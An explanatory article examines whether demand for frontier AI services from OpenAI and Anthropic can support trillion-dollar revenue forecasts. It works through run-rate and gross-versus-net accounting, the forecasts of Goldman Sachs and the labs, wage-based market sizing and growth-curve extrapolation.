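# Can demand for frontier AI services support trillion-dollar revenue forecasts?

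## The forecasts and how AI revenue is counted

Frontier AI services are paid access to the most capable artificial intelligence models. Individuals subscribe monthly, employers buy access for their staff, and software companies build the models into their own products and pay according to how much they use. The two largest sellers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The industry uses the term "labs" for companies that train frontier models and sell access to them.

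OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in revenue at a rate of about $131 billion a year. Executives, bankers and investors forecast several times that by about 2030, and Anthropic's chief executive has talked of trillions of dollars.

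People disagree about whether customers will ever spend that much. Some expect AI to earn trillions by doing work that firms now pay humans to do. Others point to the growth so far and see no reason for it to stop soon. Sceptics start from the revenue that investors need, and doubt that customers would buy enough AI at high enough prices to produce it. All of them rely on revenue figures that are easy to misread. In autumn 2026, for example, the press put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion and, nine days later, at nearly $50 billion.

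### What the labs sell

The simplest product is a subscription, which gives one person access for a flat monthly fee. A subscription that an employer buys for a worker is called a seat. Each subscription brings in the same revenue whether the customer uses the model once a week or all day.

Software developers mostly buy through an API, the interface through which their programs call a model. The lab charges for each token, a small unit of text (often a word or part of one), that the model reads or writes. Revenue therefore rises with the amount of work the model does, which is why agents matter so much to the forecasts. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using far more tokens than a chat reply. If the lab charged $10 per million tokens, a 500-token reply would earn it half a cent, while an agent that used five million tokens would earn it $50.

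Anthropic earns its revenue from metered usage and subscriptions. It sells no advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the company's October IPO prospectus that it plans to. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interviewee named Rolfes called the coding agent Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth.

OpenAI has a wider range of products, including advertising and cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026) that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Advertising makes OpenAI's total revenue a less direct measure of demand for AI, because the advertiser pays and the person using the model may pay nothing.

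Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). All three companies also compete with Anthropic for users. The labs face further competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, none of them has much control over its price.

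### Run rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic's was $16.956 billion for July to September 2026. A run rate, also called annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. No standard governs the calculation. Forlini notes that companies may start from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her which it uses.

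Anthropic's method is public. Willison (2026) quoted it in May from a column by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, and the prospectus later confirmed it:

run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

If customers ran up $5.4 billion of metered usage in 28 days and paid $0.9 billion in monthly subscriptions, the formula would give 13 × 5.4 + 12 × 0.9, or $81 billion. The split is hypothetical, but the total is the one Anthropic gave for October 31. Multiplying usage by 13 magnifies short-term changes, so another $0.5 billion of usage in those four weeks would have raised the total by $6.5 billion.

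*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the run rate was about $71 billion a month earlier. Four times the third quarter's recognized revenue is lower still, about $68 billion. These numbers are consistent because the quarter averages three months of fast growth, while the run rate reflects only the latest four weeks.

If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year, the run rate at the end of a year is *g* ln *g* / (*g* − 1) times that year's recognized revenue. This ratio is about 1.4 for a company that doubles its revenue every year and about 1.6 for one that triples it. Most long-range forecasts give revenue for a calendar year, while most headlines give run rates, so comparing the two directly makes a company seem further along than it is.

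Anthropic cautions that nobody outside the company has verified its figure, that holidays can affect it, and that it can include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds in breach of its usage policies. Nolan reports that such customers supplied an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue this year. Anthropic also tells investors to expect the growth of its run rate to slow, possibly sharply.

### Gross and net accounting, and the $70 billion that became $50 billion

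When a customer buys a lab's model through a cloud provider, the two companies share the payment, and labs differ in how they record it. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna, in which a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider. Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Both methods comply with accounting rules, because the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

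Net accounting would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue modestly. The company pays its cloud partners about 16 cents of each dollar earned through them, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story on KSL. If half of all sales go through these partners, net accounting would lower the total by about 8 percent, from $81 billion to roughly $75 billion.

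OpenAI's reported figure changed much more. On September 29 the news site Axios reported that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On October 8 the *Financial Times* reported that it was approaching $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

Accounts differ on who grossed up the figure. Dina (2026) collected them in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself indicated the figure to investors at an event. The *Financial Times* attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information, a technology news outlet, traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of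 June and the end of September.

The accounting explanation has a problem. If OpenAI's partners took a cut like the one Anthropic pays, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of sales through partners, which is two and a half times OpenAI's reported run rate. So either the $70 billion figure included sales from which OpenAI keeps little or nothing, or it was partly a mistake.

Both explanations have some support. Dina reports that around April OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Microsoft's own cloud customers, so a gross count might have added those sales back in full. A mistake would also have been easy to make. A run rate of $50 billion after 70 percent growth implies about $29 billion at the end of June, but the press had reported more than $40 billion for mid-August, a figure that still included the Microsoft revenue that OpenAI no longer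 receives. Applying Friar's 70 percent to $40 billion gives $68 billion.

Gross figures are better for measuring demand because they record what customers pay, while net figures better show what the lab keeps. OpenAI's $50 billion probably understates how much the world spends on its models, though outsiders can't say by how much.

### Adding the figures together

The combined $131 billion is Anthropic's $81 billion for October plus the roughly $50 billion that the *Wall Street Journal* reported for OpenAI at the end of November. Anthropic's figure is gross and comes from a securities filing, while OpenAI's is at least partly net and comes from anonymous sources. The total would be about $125 billion if both were net, and about $151 billion if both were gross, assuming the $70 billion figure for OpenAI is accurate.

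Adding labs' revenue to that of their resellers and suppliers causes larger errors, because it counts the same money more than once. In McKenna's example of a $100 sale with a 16 percent cut, Anthropic books $100 and the cloud company books $16, so an analyst who adds the two counts $116 of AI revenue when the customer spent only $100. Double counting also occurs when a software firm charges $20 for a coding tool and pays $12 of it to a lab for tokens, and when the lab pays a cloud company for computing power, because that payment appears in the cloud company's sales. Ehsan adds that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending.

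Exponential View, a research newsletter, has tried to remove the double counting. You and Bye cite its estimate that annual revenue from all generative AI was about $175 billion in June 2026. By late August, they described the total as approaching $200 billion and put the two big labs at $105 billion. Every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion at last count, so most of the remainder presumably goes to large technology companies with other main businesses and to firms that build products on the models.

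### Who forecasts what

"Trillion-dollar revenue" can refer to one lab, to the two leading labs together, or to the whole generative AI market. A trillion dollars is about 12 times Anthropic's current run rate, nearly 8 times the two labs' combined rate, and 5 times the estimate for the whole market.

The boldest remark came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, in a podcast interview in February 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he expected models equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data center within one to two years, and asked how long after that "the trillions in revenue" would start to arrive. He thought it would take one or two more years and could take five, though he was sceptical that it would take that long. On the shorter estimates, the revenue would start to arrive between early 2028 and early 2030,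 and on the longest, by 2033. Amodei did not specify whose revenue he meant. He made the remark as part of an argument for caution, while explaining why Anthropic bought less computing capacity than it might.

Anthropic's internal forecasts are far lower, reportedly between $190 billion and $200 billion in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). The prospectus contains no forecast.

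Goldman Sachs has produced the most detailed public year-by-year revenue forecast for a single lab. Its analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from businesses. 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Financial Times*, gives the figures for the years before 2030. Goldman showed these figures to a potential investor while marketing Anthropic's shares.

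OpenAI projected revenue of $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030 in a company presentation that the *Financial Times* obtained in September, as reported in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* gave a newer figure of $105 billion by 2027, which it labels unverified.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest | Reported by |
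|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "Trillions" from about 2028 to 2030, or 2033 at the latest | Runs Anthropic; was defending restraint in spending | Ma |
| Anthropic, internal | Reported by November 2026 | $190–200 billion in 2028 | Was preparing to sell shares | Stanciuc |
| People who spoke to Reuters about Anthropic | Reported by October 2026 | Run rate of $100 billion at the end of 2026 | Unknown | KSL |
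| Goldman Sachs, for Anthropic | November 2026 | $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029, $685 billion in 2030 | Lead bank on the share sale | 凤凰网, Stanciuc |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030 | Was raising money | 鲍 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Run rate of $70 billion or more at the end of 2026 | Was raising money | Dina |
| OpenAI (unverified) | December 2026 | $105 billion by 2027 | Was raising money | EconoTimes |

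None of the single-company forecasts in the table reaches $1 trillion by 2030. The total passes $1 trillion only if Goldman's $685 billion forecast for Anthropic is added to OpenAI's $350 billion forecast for itself, for a sum of $1,035 billion. That sum combines a bank's sales material with a company's fundraising material, and it probably mixes gross and net revenue.

Goldman's forecast of $52 billion in Anthropic revenue for 2026 is easy to believe. Anthropic had already booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it needs about $19 billion in the last quarter, and it would bring in about $20 billion if revenue stayed at October's run rate. The forecast depends mainly on growth in later years, with revenue multiplying by 2.6 in 2027, by about 1.8 a year in 2028 and 2029, and by 1.55 in 2030. Steady growth between 2027 and 2029 would put 2028 revenue at about $245 billion, roughly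 a quarter above what Anthropic reportedly expected.

A lead bank that forecasts well above its own client deserves some suspicion, because a high forecast helps it sell the client's shares. Anthropic's prospectus, the *S-1*, lists Goldman first among the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors and earn a discount on them. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts 22 underwriters in all. Goldman's incentive is a reason to want corroboration from someone with nothing to sell, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

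OpenAI's projections have a different weakness, which is their timing. The September presentation gave total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 through 2030. Steady growth from $36 billion to $350 billion would produce only about $760 billion over that period, so OpenAI must be counting on faster growth in the early years. The run rate then stayed flat through October and November, ending about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini describes. It would have to grow 40 percent in a month to reach $70 billion by the end of December. OpenAI's long-range targets have also changed substantially before. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called a much smaller projection for 2029 a fantasy.

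You and Bye, who are not selling shares to investors, make a conditional forecast for the whole industry. They argue that if the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if the models stop improving at that point. They don't say when this would happen. They reason that diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through people, firms and tasks, can keep revenue growing for years after the technology stops changing.

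Other forecasters start from the addressable market, which is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it won every customer it could conceivably serve. Investors often use a reverse valuation, which estimates the revenue needed to justify a company's price. For example, Anthropic offered its shares at a price that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. If a mature lab should be worth five times its yearly sales (a multiple chosen only for illustration), a $1.4 trillion valuation would require $280 billion in yearly revenue.

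Each of these methods requires an assumption about prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. If a lab cuts its token price by 10 percent and customers buy 20 percent more, the elasticity is −2 and revenue rises by 8 percent. If they buy only 5 percent more, revenue falls by 5.5 percent. A forecast of rising revenue in a market with falling prices therefore depends on usage growing faster than prices fall.

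### The growth that a trillion dollars requires

The yearly growth factor needed to reach a target is (target ÷ starting revenue)^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of years. Starting from late 2026, *n* is 2 for a target in late 2028 and 4 for one in late 2030.

| Whose revenue | Starting rate | Yearly growth to reach $1 trillion in two years | In three years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
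| Anthropic alone | $81 billion | 3.5× | 2.3× | 1.9× |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $131 billion | 2.8× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| All generative AI | about $200 billion | 2.2× | 1.7× | 1.5× |

The last row probably overstates the required growth a little, because its starting figure dates from August. You and Bye found that the two labs' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Every growth rate in the middle row is lower than that, but the labs would have to sustain it from a far larger base.

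The choice between gross and net accounting can determine which lab is ahead, but it makes little difference to a trillion-dollar forecast. With both labs on a net basis, the starting figure is $125 billion, which must grow 1.68 times a year to reach $1 trillion in four years. With both on a gross basis, it is $151 billion, which must grow 1.60 times a year. For a business that doubles every year, that difference is about three months of growth. The choice between run rate and recognized revenue matters slightly more, because such a business first records $1 trillion of revenue over twelve months about half a year after its run rate reaches that level.

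No company now has annual revenue of a trillion dollars. Walmart and Amazon, the largest by revenue, each take in around $700 billion a year, and Goldman expects Anthropic's revenue in 2030 to be about the same as Amazon's today. Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing power to many companies, had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 billion a year at that rate.

A trillion dollars is a little under one percent of world output, which is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. In a calculation they call very naive, You and Bye find that if the labs' revenue keeps tripling each year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They use the result only to show that either growth must slow or the economy must change. Software budgets would limit growth much sooner. The world spends somewhat more than $1 trillion a year on software of every kind, so AI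 could not earn a trillion from those budgets without displacing most of what they now buy. The larger forecasts need other sources of revenue, and the largest available is what employers pay workers.

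## The case that AI will earn trillions by doing paid work

Most business software vendors compete for a share of their customers' software budgets. People who expect trillions in AI revenue think the labs will compete for payroll spending instead. If an AI model could draft a contract, check it and negotiate the changes, a law firm would compare the model's price with an associate's salary, which is much higher than almost any software price.

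Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, explained this premise to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish*. Earlier software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. If Claude does a programmer's work from start to finish, Brunicki said, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The same reasoning applies to law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work.

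The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year in his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). This round figure is believable, since it is about 42 percent of world output and workers' pay usually makes up around half of a country's income. The world spends about 50 times as much on wages as on software.

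### Amodei's route to the trillions

Amodei's argument begins with what the models will be able to do. Anthropic describes a "country of geniuses in a data center" as AI that equals or surpasses Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use any interface that a person doing digital work uses, and can interact with the physical world. When Patel read him this description, Amodei was 90 percent sure that such AI would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. Most of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expected models to do a software engineer's entire job within one or two years.

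Patel pointed out that models don't learn on the job as people do. New employees are often not much use at first and become valuable over months, as his video editors did by learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei replied that a model can hold a million tokens in view at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. A coding model reads the whole codebase, which a new engineer might need six months to get to know. He thought existing methods were "enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue" even if nobody solves on-the-job learning. Patel answered that programmers are unusual in having a written record of nearly everything that matters to their work. If he is right, success in selling coding tools is a poor guide to how the labs will do in other occupations.

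Amodei then described adoption as "fast, but not infinitely fast". A programmer can start using Claude Code almost immediately, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the expense to managers two levels below them and plan how to introduce it to, say, 3,000 developers. He therefore pictures two steep curves, one for the models' capabilities and a later one for their adoption.

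Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then about tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" might be compelling enough to multiply revenue by three to five a year, or even ten, when revenue was already in the hundreds of billions.

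In the slowest path he found plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the country of geniuses arrives that year, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. That makes 2030 the latest date, a firmer limit than the five-year lag he had allowed for earlier in the conversation.

So far, revenue has kept up with this account. OpenAI and Anthropic together already bring in more than $100 billion a year. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025. Tenfold yearly growth would have raised it to about $61 billion by the end of October 2026, but Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion, close to the $81 billion that Anthropic reported. But growth has slowed. Tenfold yearly growth requires 78 percent a quarter, and Anthropic's recognized revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. These figures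 also test only the early part of Amodei's path, since the jump from hundreds of billions to trillions depends on models that no lab has yet put on sale.

### The $40 trillion market

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic would tell investors its addressable market was above $30 trillion. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the company reached this number by considering all the work AI models could complete, so it counts human labor and not software spending. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the figure had grown to $40 trillion. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) ties it to the economic value of what knowledge workers produce. Workers produce more value than they earn, which may explain why a figure for knowledge workers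 alone is so close to Patel's $50 trillion for everyone's wages.

Analysts harshly criticized the $30 trillion market Anthropic described. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the figure nonsense and pointed out that the entire output of the United States is $32.5 trillion. That comparison overstates the problem, because Anthropic sells to the whole world, and $30 trillion is a quarter of world output. Dina more usefully compared the figure with the revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Their combined revenue last year was $2.4 trillion, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

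In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) calls the addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. Before its share sale earlier that year, SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion addressable market, most of it from AI. Damodaran thought the estimate for its AI business was closer to hallucination than to analysis.

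Defenders accept that an addressable market is an upper limit on revenue, not a forecast. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would read the $40 trillion figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models from Anthropic's contracts and upcoming products. Defenders can also point out that $1 trillion in revenue would be only 2.5 percent of that figure.

But a small percentage of an enormous market can be very hard to win. When Uber sold shares in 2019, it claimed a $6 trillion market, calculated from all travel by private car and public transport. Five years later its revenue was about $44 billion, or 0.7 percent of that. The same share of $40 trillion would be about $290 billion. Uber was one of the successes, whereas the office-rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in 2019 and then abandoned its share sale.

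### Turning wages into revenue

A more informative estimate starts from wages and takes account of each thing that stands between a worker's pay and a lab's revenue:

revenue = wage bill × share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks that employers hand over × AI's price as a fraction of the wage × the labs' share of that price

Suppose a worker earns $80,000 a year and AI can do 40 percent of the job, measured by pay, or $32,000 of work. The employer gives half of that work, worth $16,000, to AI. The AI costs a fifth of what the worker would have cost, so the employer pays $3,200. Half of that goes to the software company that built the product, leaving the AI lab with $1,600 a year, or about $133 a month.

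At that rate, the labs would need 625 million such workers to earn a trillion dollars. The United States has 159 million jobs in total, according to *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026).

The next table applies the formula to the $50 trillion wage bill. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Tasks AI can do | Share handed over | AI's price as a fraction of the wage | Labs' share of the price | Labs' yearly revenue |
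|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 60% | $3.8 trillion |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | $1 trillion |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 50% | $1 trillion |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% | $1 trillion |
| 40% | 50% | 2% | 50% | $100 billion |
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 25% | $63 billion |

Any combination that multiplies to 2 percent of today's wages gives $1 trillion. That sounds easy, and it is the optimists' best argument, because the other 98 percent of the value of those wages could go to someone else. The two leading labs now take in the equivalent of about 0.26 percent, though some of that comes from consumers and advertisers and is unrelated to payroll.

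The same arithmetic can also produce a much lower forecast. The last row halves every percentage in the first $1 trillion row. None of the new values is absurd, yet revenue falls by a factor of 16, to less than half of what the two labs earn today.

AI revenue depends on price as much as on capability. Ivezic calculates that $2.5 trillion of yearly AI revenue could correspond to 25 million jobs or to 250 million, depending on how much of the value AI companies keep. That is $100,000 of revenue per job in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

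The $50 trillion also includes the pay of builders, nurses, drivers and others whose work is largely physical. AI could not do most of that work without robots. Amodei expects robotics to earn trillions as well, but a year or two later.

### Whether employers will hand over the work

Amodei attributes most of the gap between the work AI can do and the work it is given to the slowness of large organizations. Patel suspects that this explanation is "cope", an excuse for models that aren't good enough yet. Companies still hire people, even though AI should in some ways be easier to take on. It can read a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer who has vetted one copy has vetted them all. Patel himself hires people even for simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He found that models did a seven-out-of-ten job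 and that he couldn't coach them to do better.

Amodei has been making the opposite case since at least 2025, when he discussed it with the Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that models could already do far more than companies were using them for, and that a single large company could gain billions of dollars even if the models never improved. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk, for example, normally took about nine weeks to write up the results of a clinical trial. Claude produced the report in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. The example supports Amodei on the size of the saving, but the need for human checking also shows why the share of work handed to AI may stay below 100 percent.

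If organizations are the obstacle, revenue should keep rising as they adapt, even with today's models, but if the models lack something that human workers have, revenue will depend on research that may not succeed. Coding fits Amodei's account fairly well, because programmers are quick to try new tools and coding was the fastest-growing use of Claude when he spoke to Collison.

Governments could also limit how much work AI takes over. Damodaran points out that the scenarios with the largest market for AI are also those in which many people lose well-paid jobs. In The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder*, he says half of white-collar workers could lose their jobs. He expects some governments to require employers to keep people in jobs AI could do, or to go on paying the staff they replace. The first rule would reduce the share of work given to AI,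 and the second would remove much of the reason to replace staff. Amodei doubts that regulation will hold back AI's benefits much in rich countries, because he thinks regulators there struggle to stop anything that is clearly useful and makes a lot of money. But he was talking mainly about new medicines, and voters would probably support rules that protect jobs more than rules that hold back medicines.

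### Who keeps the savings

Suppose AI can do an hour of work that used to cost $50, and running the model costs $1. The price could settle anywhere between $1 and $50. If many companies sell equally good models, competition will push the price toward $1, and the customer will keep nearly all the savings. Brunicki, who accepts that AI competes for wages, warned Nolan that cheaper models built on open systems for particular industries could take much of the market from Anthropic.

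Amodei replies that frontier AI will have few sellers, perhaps three or four, because entering the business takes enormous amounts of money and expertise. He compares the industry to cloud computing and adds that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He expects a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the market price.

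In the simplest textbook version, *n* identical firms charge their cost plus 1/(*n* + 1) of the gap between that cost and the most any customer would pay. With three firms, a cost of $1 and a maximum of $50, the price is $13.25, or about a quarter of the old wage. That is slightly better for the labs than the 20 percent in the worked example. The result holds only if no new firms enter the market, and a good enough open-weight model would allow them to.

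Amodei also expects labs to charge for some work according to its value. Telling someone to restart a computer might be worth a few cents, he said, while telling a drug company how to rearrange a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars, even if both answers use the same number of tokens. He thinks some customers will eventually pay for results, or by the hour as they do for labor. A lab would struggle to maintain such prices if a rival could give the same answer.

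### AI that speeds up its own development

The labs already use their models to build the next ones. Amodei estimated in February that coding models were speeding up the work by 15 to 20 percent overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing. He cited Amdahl's law, which states that the part of a process that stays slow limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes half of the research work ten times faster, the whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for removing the remaining slow steps, so that AI carries out the full cycle of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as the core business plan in the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

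Faster research could widen the market by producing better models, which can do more tasks and may command higher prices. Amodei told Collison that drug companies often decide a model is worth about ten times as much when it goes from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. This is a seller's account of what buyers think, and customers don't always pay what they say something is worth. Amodei also thinks AI could make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, though the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Four years of 15 percent growth would take world output from $120 trillion to about $210 trillion, and a trillion dollars of AI revenue would then be less than half a percent of it.

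A lab earns nothing from using its own models for its own research unless someone outside buys the result. If all the leading labs improve at the same rate, competition may pass most of the gain to customers. Patel noted that the labs were overtaking one another every few months, which he would not expect if a better coding model gave its maker a lasting lead. Amodei answered that a 5 percent speed-up had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only beginning to build. He conceded that if AI models learn to build new models by themselves, that ability could spread throughout the economy, and he wasn't sure any company would then have lasting protection from competitors. Self-improvement is therefore a good reason to expect more capable models soon, but a weaker one to expect the labs to charge high prices for them.

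### Work that nobody pays for today

The wage formula assumes that employers want the same amount of work as before, but people usually buy more of something when it becomes much cheaper. If AI does a task for a fifth of the wage and employers respond by buying five times as much of that work, they spend as much on AI as they did on workers. In the first of the $1 trillion rows, that would raise the labs' revenue to $5 trillion.

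Some of the new demand may come from industries that don't exist yet. The economist Arnold Kling makes this point in EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects* (2026), citing the transformation of American homes during the 20th century. A calculation based on existing industries would miss new ones, so estimates of the addressable market could be too low as well as too high. Kling gives no estimate of his own. Amodei expects new uses to emerge by trial and error through the API. In his account, a thousand people experiment with each generation of models, a hundred of them start companies, and two or three of those companies define how people use that generation.

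Patel asked why, if AI had made programming so much cheaper, he couldn't see a large increase in new software. Amodei agreed that writing code faster removes only one of the obstacles to producing something useful, and said this was one reason the effects would take time.

Amodei's most ambitious example of new work is curing diseases, but he doesn't know how much of the money would go to AI companies and how much to drugmakers. He expects much of the benefit to go to patients, who would gain far more than they paid. Clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval also take time. Even in an emergency, Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public. On Amodei's slow path, where the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, few of the drugs it invented would be on sale by 2030.

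## The case from the growth of revenue so far

A forecaster can also arrive at trillion-dollar revenue by extrapolating from past growth, without predicting which jobs AI will do. Revenue from frontier AI has multiplied every year since 2023, and people who predicted a slowdown have usually predicted it too early. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep tripling their combined run rate each year, it will pass $1 trillion in autumn 2028.

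You and Bye add the two labs' revenue together because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival, so its growth alone is a poor guide to the market's. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. At the rate of that last increase, 3.5 times in under eight months, revenue would grow 7.5 times in a full year.

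Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning for slower growth that year. It thought Anthropic's growth might have started slowing already, from tenfold a year to sevenfold. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in three months. Epoch AI had also extended each lab's trend and estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. Anthropic reached $47 billion in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that the company told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July, and it reached $65 billion.

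These figures are rough. Most come from leaks and company announcements, and Epoch AI assumed in its early revenue series that a reported number could be off by 30 percent in either direction. Outside estimates also vary. In July, Axios relayed an estimate of about $120 billion for the two labs, well above You and Bye's count a month later. You and Bye also saw hints of slowing within 2026. The combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, then took around four months to double again. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates are as uncertain as the amounts.

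Nobody thinks the trend can last indefinitely. If the labs' revenue tripled every year, it would equal world output in about six years. You and Bye add that it would equal a year's growth in world output in less than four years, so the rest of the economy would constrain the trend well before the sixth year.

Revenue could still reach a trillion dollars if the trend doesn't last that long. Growth usually fades as an industry matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50 percent a year, then to between 20 and 30 percent (You and Bye). If that sequence began now, the labs' revenue would grow from $131 billion to $393 billion in late 2027, $786 billion in late 2028 and about $1.2 trillion in late 2029. But if the last year of tripling is already over and the sequence starts with doubling, revenue would reach only about $610 billion by late 2030.

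### Three curves that fit the same figures

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every year. An S-curve starts out the same way, but it bends as it nears a ceiling, because fewer customers and tasks remain to be won. The standard formula is:

revenue after *t* years = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*R* − 1) × *g*^(−*t*))

Here *R* is the starting revenue, *g* is the early yearly growth factor and *K* is the ceiling. Long growth curves are often stacked S-curves, as You and Bye point out. In that case each new ability, such as chat or, later, coding agents, opens a market with its own ceiling, and total revenue is the sum across these markets.

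The table compares the three curves, using invented numbers in billions of dollars. The exponential triples each year. The single S-curve also triples at first, but its ceiling is $100 billion. The stacked version adds a second wave that starts at $1 billion in year 3, grows about tenfold a year at first and has a ceiling of $1 trillion.

| Year | Exponential | Single S-curve | Stacked S-curves |
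|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 81 | 45 | 55 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 162 |
| 6 | 729 | 88 | 588 |

After two years the columns differ by about 7 percent, far less than the likely error in any one revenue report. By year 4 the exponential is clearly ahead. But an analyst watching the stacked version that year would see growth fall from 2.7× to 2.4× and could reasonably conclude that the market was maturing, even though revenue triples the following year.

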